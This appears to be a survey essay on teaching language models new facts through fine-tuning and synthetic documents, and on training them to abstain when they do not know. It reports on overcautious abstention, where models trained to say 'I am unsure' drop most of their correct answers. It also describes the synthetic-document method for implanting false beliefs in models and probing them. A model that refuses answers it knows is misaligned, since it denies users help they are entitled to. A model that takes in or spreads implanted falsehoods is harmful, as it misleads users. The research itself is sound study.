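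2. It then takes the entities two or three at a time and writes a passage about how they are related in that document.
3. The smaller model that is to learn the material, Llama 3 8B, trains on all these passages for two epochs by ordinary next-token prediction, with some general web text mixed in.

The source was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. EntiGraph used GPT-4 to expand this into 455 million tokens, 350 times as many. Yang and colleagues then tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles without showing it the text. Accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22% after training on the generated passages. The starting figure is well above the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because some wrong options are easy to rule out. GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the articles, so the smaller model's improvement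 didn't come only from GPT-4's existing knowledge of them.

EntiGraph outperformed two simpler methods. Training on the 1.3 million original tokens lowered the model's accuracy, and simple paraphrasing raised it much more slowly than EntiGraph did as the amount of text grew.

Retrieving passages from the articles and putting them in the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 60.35%. EntiGraph therefore gave about 80% of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two gave 62.60%. But 60.35% is a low benchmark, since GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the right article in its prompt. Much of the small model's shortfall therefore came from its weaker ability to understand the articles.

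Accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of learning, in which the source states direct links between some of $V$ entities and a language model trained on it memorises only those links. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, the language model memorises both links but does not learn the one between A and C.

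In each round, EntiGraph picks two entities $x$ and $y$ at random. If a chain of stated links leads from $x$ to $y$, it writes down the link from $x$ to every entity along the chain. A missing link from $x$ to $z$ therefore gets filled in whenever the chosen $y$ is $z$ itself or lies beyond $z$ on a chain. If $k$ of the $V(V-1)$ possible pairs would do this, the chance that the link is still missing after $t$ rounds is

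$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{V(V-1)}\right)^t.$$

Averaging over all the links gives the share that the model knows:

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\left(1 - \frac{k}{V(V-1)}\right)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the source states, $C$ is roughly the further share that can be deduced from it, and $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of those links that have a given $k$. Links with a large $k$ fill in early and the rest take much longer, so growth is fast at first, then slows over a long stretch and levels off at $p + C$.

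The formula fits the measured accuracies well, although it is flexible enough to fit many smooth curves. Its more useful implication is the plateau. Rewriting makes a source easier to learn from, but it can't supply a fact that neither appears in the source nor follows from it. (The writing model might add something from its own knowledge, but then nobody has checked it against the source.)

### SPA and Active Reading

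Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, replaced the entity graph with seven fixed prompts, based on research into how people study, and ran them repeatedly over the source. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers and a teacher-style explanation.

Their most striking result comes from 200 short Wikipedia passages in the question-answering dataset SQuAD. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the synthetic text and was trained on it. Before training, it answered 31.31% of 974 questions about the passages correctly. After training on 120 million synthetic tokens, it answered 91.27% correctly, compared with 91.38% when it could read the passages. On this test, at least, training the content into the weights worked about as well as putting the passages in the prompt.

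*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) has a model generate its own training text. For each document, the model first proposes study strategies that suit the material, such as making a timeline for a historical period, and then writes text by applying each strategy. One version also gives the model a description of the kind of test it will take. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions, and compared several kinds of synthetic text at about 4 billion words each. Accuracy was 7.42% before training, 15.92% after repeating the articles, 25.74% after paraphrases, 47.87% after synthetic questions and answers, and 66.25% after Active Reading. The original model scored 65.85% when the right article was in its prompt.

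| Method and source | Synthetic text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With source text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, 265 articles and books | 455M tokens | 39.49 | 56.22 | 60.35 (retrieved) |
| SPA, the same 265 | 455M tokens | 39.27 | 57.03 | – |
| SPA, 200 Wikipedia passages | 120M tokens | 31.31 | 91.27 | 91.38 |
| SPA, 609 articles, questions that combine several of them (Qwen2.5-7B) | 15M tokens | 60.91 | 86.64 | – |
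| Active Reading, Wikipedia articles | about 4B words | 7.42 | 66.25 | 65.85 |

Lin and colleagues checked whether each kind of synthetic text contained the answers to a sample of 100 test questions. Synthetic question-answer pairs included the most of these answers, yet the model learned much less from them than from Active Reading. So fine-tuning data has to contain the answer, but that isn't enough. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since the question-answer pairs resembled one another much more closely than the Active Reading texts did.

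Variety made less difference in SPA's test on the 200 passages. At 120 million tokens, simple paraphrases reached 86.86% and plain questions and answers 89.63%, not far behind SPA. Each passage is only about 150 tokens long and had 600,000 tokens of synthetic text written about it, so even monotonous writing will cover everything in it many times. The exception was SEAL, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text. It led at small scales but levelled off at 74.23% because its output had become repetitive.

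Extra text helped less on the longer QuALITY articles. SPA's score rose from 52.26% with 27 million tokens to 57.03% with 455 million, a little over one point for each doubling.

Some of these gains may come from making faintly stored facts easier to recall, not from adding new ones. The SQuAD passages and the articles used for Active Reading come from Wikipedia, which base models see repeatedly in pre-training. Lin and colleagues chose their set partly for that reason. The companies in the KItCAT experiments are fictitious, so no model can have read about them. The better methods there still raised accuracy from 6.8% to about 27%, so models can learn entirely new facts, although those experiments used far less text.

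### Keeping the fact apart from the skill

A model can learn new facts from documents and still make up answers about everything else, which is the main concern behind the matching view. Results from Yang and colleagues ease this concern somewhat. After training their models on documents, they gave them ordinary instruction tuning and asked them to summarize the articles from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles added many false claims but few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added true claims with only a small increase in false ones.

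In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) trace the bluffing, as Schulman does, to SFT answers that rely on facts the model lacks. Their method, Prereq-Tune, therefore teaches the model those facts first. It uses two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed.

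1. Train a knowledge adapter $\Delta_K$ on statements of all the facts that the SFT answers will need, with each fact in several paraphrases.
2. Freeze it, and train a skill adapter $\Delta_S$ on the SFT examples with both adapters in place, so that the model answering is $\theta_0 + \Delta_K + \Delta_S$.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_S$.

The first step teaches the model the missing information just before it trains on the correcting data, so the data then match what it knows. In Gao's formula, this step supplies the hidden information $h$ through the model's weights instead of the prompt.

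In a stronger version of the method, Liu and colleagues made several knowledge adapters, each with different facts about the same fictitious people. The SFT questions stayed the same, but the right answers depended on which knowledge adapter was in place. The skill adapter could therefore do well only by using the facts in the current knowledge adapter.

Liu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write biographies of real people and measured the share of claims that were correct. Accuracy was 32.70% after ordinary SFT on real biographies and 41.16% after SFT on only the people the model already knew about. Using entirely fictitious data, Prereq-Tune reached 45.30%, while ordinary SFT on the same data reached 15.44%. Part of Prereq-Tune's advantage over ordinary SFT came from making fewer claims (16.0 per biography against 20.8), but it also led when they compared models that made similar numbers of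 claims.

They also checked that the knowledge and skill adapters had separate functions. They trained two new knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about people who were absent from the training data of both the base model and the skill adapter. For example, one adapter's data described Mira Telka as an astrophysicist and the other's as an architect. The model's answers matched the attached adapter's facts about 95% of the time. Without either adapter, the model did no better than one not trained on the fictitious data.

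This is good evidence against the idea that unknown facts in SFT answers must teach a model to guess. The harm depends on whether the model has learned the fact by the time SFT trains it to give that fact as an answer. But the biography results don't show fine-tuning adding facts, because Liu and colleagues discard the knowledge adapter. Only the test with conflicting facts shows this, and it covers simple facts about invented people.

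### Are taught facts held like other facts?

A model can answer a question correctly without using the fact anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false statements in models to test how deep the learning goes. The training loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so implanting a false statement that contradicts what a model knows is much the same task as correcting an error.

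Their technique, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the statement is true. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F), the description also gives background and consequences. A language model plans the kinds of documents that world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then drafts and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually to teach it a single false fact. They compared this with a persuasive system prompt and with *mechanistic editing*, which alters the weights thought to store a fact.

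They tested *generality* by giving the model tasks where the fact matters but goes unmentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model used the false fact in these tasks when it was introduced through synthetic documents or prompting, but mostly did not when it was introduced through mechanistic editing.

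To test *robustness*, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly continued to assert it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. More reasoning before the answer made almost no difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

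The third test was of *internal representation*. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it usually classed the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false. They also used a stricter, adversarial probe to search for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, including true statements they had implanted in the same way. It identified most of the falsehoods.

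| Kind of false fact | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The adversarial probe missed all of these |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The adversarial probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenge, but the adversarial probe caught it |
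| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the adversarial probe caught it |

In the gravity example, the trained model only half learned the inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but labelled it false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it.

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks because Slocum and colleagues made many of those statements by denying that some surprising real event had happened, and the model leaned towards the denial before any training. They also warn that a probe can detect something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, which may have left a recognisable trace. With those reservations, the results support the claim that enough varied documents can make a model treat a new statement much as it treats what it learned in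 pre-training, unless the statement contradicts basic knowledge.

#### Facts supplied in the prompt

Training a separate model for each set of facts is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They put each synthetic document after the corresponding fact, so that the model learned to write as if the stated fact were true. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary questions with the original model's answers, a form of self-distillation. They then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on, and counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

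Belief on simple questions rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when a user pushed back, these models gave in more often than models trained on one fact. They also did badly on events after their training data ended, which were the easiest facts to implant in the earlier study. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because a model with no knowledge of an event tends to attribute it to the prompt.

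This teaches the model a general skill of using the facts it has been given, much like Prereq-Tune's skill adapter, rather than putting facts into the weights. The skill improves as training includes more distinct facts. In the study, models trained with the one-fact method lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the prompt-based model kept most of it.

### Is this pre-training under another name?

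A defender of matched data can accept all these results and reply that none of them concerns fine-tuning as developers practise it. Yang and colleagues call their own procedure continued pre-training, and the name fits, because the model trains on documents mixed with general web text and predicts every token. The amount of data can also be on the scale of pre-training. Lin and colleagues later applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens. Their training run covered 8 trillion tokens, including repeats and general text, which is more than Olmo 3's entire pre-training. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

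Direct comparisons seem to support the same reply. Xue and colleagues found that continued pre-training on medical, legal and financial text raised scores in those fields by 9.4 to 14.1 points, whereas more epochs of SFT added little. Lee and colleagues also report Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that questions and answers about some facts improved a model's recall of other facts when included in pre-training, but not when introduced later, in instruction tuning.

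But "pre-training" covers several factors: when the training happens, how much text is used, whether it consists of documents or answers, and how the optimiser is set. Some of the experiments separate these factors.

Fine-tuning can add facts to a model even after instruction tuning. Slocum et al. and Pulivarthi et al. both did this.

The question-and-answer format is evidently no barrier to adding knowledge either, if there are enough examples. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, trained base models on 1 to 5 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Wikipedia. Qwen3-4B's average score on six tests of factual knowledge rose from 16.1 to 22.8, but only to 18.3 when they did not control how the questions were spread over subjects. Progress on obscure facts was slow (3.5 to 8.0 on SimpleQA). These results also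 weaken the comparison by Xue and colleagues. Extra epochs of SFT repeat the same examples, while continued pre-training brings in new text, so their two conditions differ in the volume and variety of data as well as in training stage.

Training settings affect how well fine-tuning adds facts. Lin and colleagues first used a typical fine-tuning learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), which worked for their small set of articles. When they added 4 and then 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, recall of the original ones fell substantially. They fixed this by using a learning rate 30 times higher and mixing in much more general pre-training text.

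That experiment also suggests that recall depends on more than the amount of text about a fact. Lin and colleagues kept the number of training steps on the target articles at 5,000 while reducing their share of all training from 80% to 2.5%. Recall was poor at some intermediate proportions, where the models gave sensible but wrong answers, such as naming an award's winner from the wrong year. Recall recovered as the share of other text grew further. Lin and colleagues leave the reason open.

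If success depends on volume, variety and settings, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. An ordinary SFT set states each fact about once, in one form, which is a poor way to teach it. A developer can put new facts into varied documents, train the model on them first, and instruction-tune afterwards, as Yang and colleagues did. By then the model knows the facts, so SFT answers that use them match its knowledge.

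How many documents each correction needs is still in dispute, as are the hard cases. Sutradhar and Roger saw little benefit beyond about 100 documents per fact, but they measured how well the skill carried over to other facts, not how firmly the model learned the facts it was trained on. The successful experiments mostly used very large amounts of text, and none of them looked for the smallest amount that would work.

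Training on many documents may also be insufficient when a fact contradicts what the model has already learned. A model trained on 40,000 documents about the false inverse cube law of gravity still abandoned it when challenged. True corrections may be easier to instill. The false law conflicts with nearly everything else a model has learned about physics and astronomy, whereas Pluto's new status conflicts with many old sentences but fits the rest of what the model has learned about the solar system. Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how plausible they were to the model, but plausibility combines how often the model has read the opposing claim with how much of its other knowledge depends on that claim. An experiment that varied the two separately, using true corrections, would show which of them makes an old claim hard to replace.

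## The view that fine-tuning should teach the model where its knowledge ends

On the boundary view, when the model can't answer a question in the training data, the developer keeps the question and changes the target answer to "I don't know". Defenders of matched data would drop the question, and defenders of correcting data would teach the answer thoroughly, perhaps with thousands of documents. In Gao's birth-year example, the model bluffed because its annotators knew the year and never expressed doubt. If the target answer is "I don't know" for every question the model can't answer, imitating the target answers should produce honest replies.

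### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ask what a model can learn from an example whose answer it lacks. When a question is familiar, the base model already associates it with the right answer, and training only has to strengthen the association. An unfamiliar question offers little to strengthen, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Let $U$ be the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The best single distribution of answers to give to all of them is

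$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. They hypothesize that a model learns the blind guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of target answers in the unfamiliar examples. If a share $q_y$ of them have the answer $y$, the average loss is $-\sum_y q_y \log P(y)$, which is lowest when $P(y) = q_y$. Suppose the answers to the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are half B and half C. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ per question. It can lower the loss to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ by splitting its probability evenly between B and C, without learning any facts. If every unfamiliar example has the target "I don't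 know", a model can bring the loss on them to zero by always giving that answer.

Gao's imitator guesses from its vague beliefs about the chemist, but falls back on the blind guess when it has none. Many real questions lie between these extremes, and Kang and colleagues say their account doesn't yet describe this middle ground.

### Changing only the target answers

They tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, first with MMLU. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread over A to D. In the other, this was true only of familiar questions, and the correct letters for unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even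 spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards B and C.

The second test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that a model answers in its own words. Here a question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. Kang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the target answers.

| Target answers in training | Familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
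|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Mostly correct answers | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" | No more "I don't know" than on familiar questions |

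Placing "I don't know" targets at random fails because nothing about a question then predicts whether it has one. The model learns to give that answer equally often on all questions, as with Gao's annotators who couldn't find one birth year in twenty. A developer can't teach a model its limits by adding some admissions of ignorance written by people, because the admissions have to match gaps in that particular model's knowledge. The method needs a probe to find those gaps.

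### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever reply earns the most on average over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and compared two rewards for abstaining, 0 and −3. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

If the reward for abstaining is 0, the model should answer only when its expected reward for answering, $5p - 3$, is above 0, which means $p > 0.6$. If the reward for abstaining is −3, answering is always at least as good, because $5p - 3$ is never below −3. The model that puts 40% on 1912 as the chemist's birth year has an expected reward of −1 for answering, so it should abstain in the first case and guess in the second.

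The tuned models behaved this way on both MMLU and TriviaQA. On unfamiliar questions, models that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed, while those that lost no points for it increasingly abstained. Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues had used SFT to make the models abstain 40% or 50% of the time, so there were already some abstentions to reinforce.

#### Long answers

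"I don't know" is a poor reply to a request for a biography if the model knows the person's profession but not their birthplace. The ideal training target would include only the details the model knows, but such targets take a lot of work to write. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Checking every claim with their automated fact-checker during training would have been too slow, so they trained a *reward model* to predict the scores.

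A reward model also makes a blind guess about unfamiliar answers. It rated them as correct when all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, and as false when they were all false. A reward model trained on a better-informed writer's answers can therefore learn to approve claims it can't check, and then reward the main model for making them.

Kang and colleagues trained their reward model on answers sampled from its own base model. On topics unfamiliar to the base model, most of those answers are false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. In biographies, 47% of claims were true after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and 64% after reinforcement learning with their reward model. For book and film plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Their model stated about as many true facts as the other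 reinforcement-learning model and far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. Their model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong only about the short films.

### Tests that reward guessing

A developer can train a model to abstain and then pick a different version because it scores better on a test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests favour guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so abstaining is never the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and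 its instructions may score an admission of ignorance lower than a reply that contains falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (They give 2 points for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Halving Kang and colleagues' rewards gives +1 and −1.5, which matches a threshold of 60%. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can do best at every setting by being bold or cautious as required. Without it, a bold model wins when penalties are low and a cautious one when they are high.

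They also argue that guessing begins in pre-training. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a base model's error rate must be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be new, which uses the share of observations seen only once so far. It also assumes the model is roughly *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right, which the pre-training loss encourages. A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

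If this is right, matched data can keep fine-tuning from worsening the base model's tendency to guess at facts it never learned, but it won't remove that tendency. Some other part of the training has to teach the model to abstain.

#### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions that models answer in their own words. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on the test in late October, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The lowest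 hallucination rates on the company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are 4%, for Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is over half of the 21% it doesn't get right, which means it often guesses when it lacks the answer. Few of its answers are false because it has the knowledge to answer most of the questions correctly.

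Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its Intelligence Index on accuracy in this test and 5% on avoiding hallucination, a step in the direction that Kalai and colleagues recommend. But the formula can lower a model's score when the model learns something. Suppose a model gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on nine. If it learns the answer to one of those nine, it still gives 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). With these weights, its index score would fall slightly.

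### The Llama 3 probe and its successors

Meta used boundary training in 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues start from the principle that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Their procedure uses Llama 3 at almost every step.

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data, and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
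2. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
3. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference, and whether it is informative.
4. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the target.

Because pre-training text contains errors, they also collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

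Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfQA*, also from Meta, simplified this to one rule. They asked Llama 3.1 70B about 3,000 simple facts from the database DBpedia, such as attributes of people and places. The training target was the correct answer if the model was right and "I am unsure about the answer" if it was wrong. They also added the instruction "Answer only if you are confident" to the prompt. For comparison, they trained another version on the correct answer to every question. The table gives results in per cent, all with the added instruction, on SimpleQA and on CRAG, which mixes simple questions with ones that need some reasoning.

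| Target answers | SimpleQA: right | Abstained | Wrong | CRAG: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 57.5 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Correct answer to every question | 17.8 | 13.7 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 14.2 | 32.1 |
| "I am unsure" where the model was wrong | 4.9 | 93.1 | 2.1 | 39.4 | 56.2 | 4.4 |

The results support Schulman's prediction. Training on correct answers the model didn't know nearly doubled its wrong answers on SimpleQA and raised its correct answers by only one point. Changing the targets for those questions nearly eliminated the wrong answers.

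### Refusing too much

The model also stopped giving about 70% of its right answers on SimpleQA. On CRAG, its right answers fell by 18.1 points and its wrong answers by 15.8 points. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 15% more harm than a right answer does good.

The training questions affect how often a model refuses. When Huang and colleagues took them from MMLU, which mixes facts with reasoning, the model abstained on 92.7% of CRAG questions. Adding 10,000 ordinary instruction examples to the DBpedia questions also made the model refuse more often, and its share of correct answers on CRAG fell to 22.4%. Under a stricter rule, which counted a fact as known only if the model was right in at least four of five attempts, it answered less than 1% of SimpleQA questions.

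The added instruction gives users some control. Without it, the trained model answered 17.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.0% and 35.9% for the original model, also without the instruction. The instruction resembles the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues want, although "confident" is less exact than a number.

Reinforcement learning seems to reduce this drawback. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, so the model learns to abstain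 on questions it usually gets wrong. If abstaining also earned −1, it would never score better than a wrong answer.

They compared this with ordinary SFT and with SFT that used "I don't know" as the target whenever all 256 sampled answers were wrong. These are averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four question-answering tests, without a search tool.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
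| None | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 |
| SFT, correct answers only | 24.8 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| SFT, "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| RL, −1 for abstaining | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| RL, 0 for abstaining | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 |

The SFT model trained to say "I don't know" and the RL model that could abstain freely abstained about equally often, but the RL model gave about 50% more right answers. It was better at choosing when to abstain. SFT on correct answers alone also reduced the number of right answers, so abstention doesn't explain all of the SFT model's losses. RL reduced right answers too in at least one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%, but SFT with "I don't know" targets reduced them further, to 9.8%.

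### Facts the model holds but didn't recall

A probe tests recall, so a developer who relies on one may train a model to disclaim facts that are in its weights. Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the target even for some questions that the base model had answered correctly in five of 12 samples. Those facts would count as known under SliCK. In Meta's Llama 3 procedure, every question comes from pre-training text, so the model has already been trained on each fact it learns to disclaim, and it may have stored some of them.

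Abstaining may be the right lesson for a model that has to answer at once. An answer that is right 5 times in 12 has an expected reward of about −0.9 under Kang and colleagues' rule, so abstaining is better. But if the model could have recalled the fact with a different wording or some time to reason, an SFT target fixed before training still teaches it to abstain. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers, so a fact that it begins to recall starts to earn rewards. None of these experiments separates missing facts from stored ones that the model failed to recall, so they don't show how much boundary training suppresses knowledge the model has.

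Wrongly disclaiming knowledge of a fact does much less harm when the model can look the fact up. Huang and colleagues ran a search alongside their model and used the result only if the model was unsure or the question was about something that changes over time. This system answered 77.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 78.1% when it always used the search. On CRAG, it answered 62.3% correctly, compared with 61.1%, and the median wait fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

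This approach handles false beliefs less well than gaps in knowledge. A model trained on text from before 2006 might call Pluto the ninth planet in every sample. A probe would mark the answer as wrong, and the target would become "I don't know", but the model's confidence wouldn't distinguish this belief from its true ones. Huang and colleagues found that answers Llama 3.1 70B rated at 80% confidence on CRAG were right only 33% of the time. They got better estimates by asking each question 20 times and counting how often the model gave the same answer, but a false answer repeated every time would still score high. The model would also answer without waiting for a search. To correct such a belief, a developer has to supply the true fact.

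## Does learning new facts damage old ones, and why?

A model that learns a new fact, even a true one, may start to give wrong answers to other questions it used to answer correctly. Matched data avoid this risk by leaving new facts out. How strongly this favors matching depends on how large the damage is, what causes it and whether developers can prevent it another way.

### Damage that comes late in training

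Gekhman and colleagues designed their 2024 study, which introduced SliCK, to measure this damage. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is. The training sets were all the same size, but the share of Unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%. The test questions asked for the same kinds of fact about other people and places, so memorising the training answers did not help. If test accuracy fell, the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

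They checked each model at its best point, which came after 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs, when it answered every training question correctly. The models learned Unknown answers much more slowly than Known ones, so at their best point they had learned most of the Known answers but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but it made a large difference after 50 epochs. By then, models trained without Unknown questions had lost very little accuracy. The other models had lost more accuracy the more Unknown answers they had learned.

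A simple formula fits the results across all the training sets and epochs, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the number of Known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same for Unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is Unknown. When the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, the formula gives

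$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0 = 40.55,$$

and when it has learned everything,

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4.$$

The formula therefore predicts that learning the new facts lowers the score by 4.15 points. The real model's score fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula's predictions for both scores are about 2.4 points too low, but its prediction for the drop is almost exactly right.

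A loss of four points looks small partly because the test included many questions the model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one SliCK class at a time and tested them on each class separately, which shows the damage more clearly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training questions | All test questions, best point | After 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, best point | After 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test questions, best point | After 50 epochs |
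|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 |

The model that learned only Unknown facts failed over 40% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly under every prompt.

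Training on MaybeKnown questions gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, which the model knew best, mainly because it taught the model to answer other MaybeKnown questions. The natural mixture, which included Unknown questions, did equally well at its best point in training. A developer who stops there therefore gains little from filtering, although a model that learns many tasks at once may have a different best point for each. Stopping early also doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

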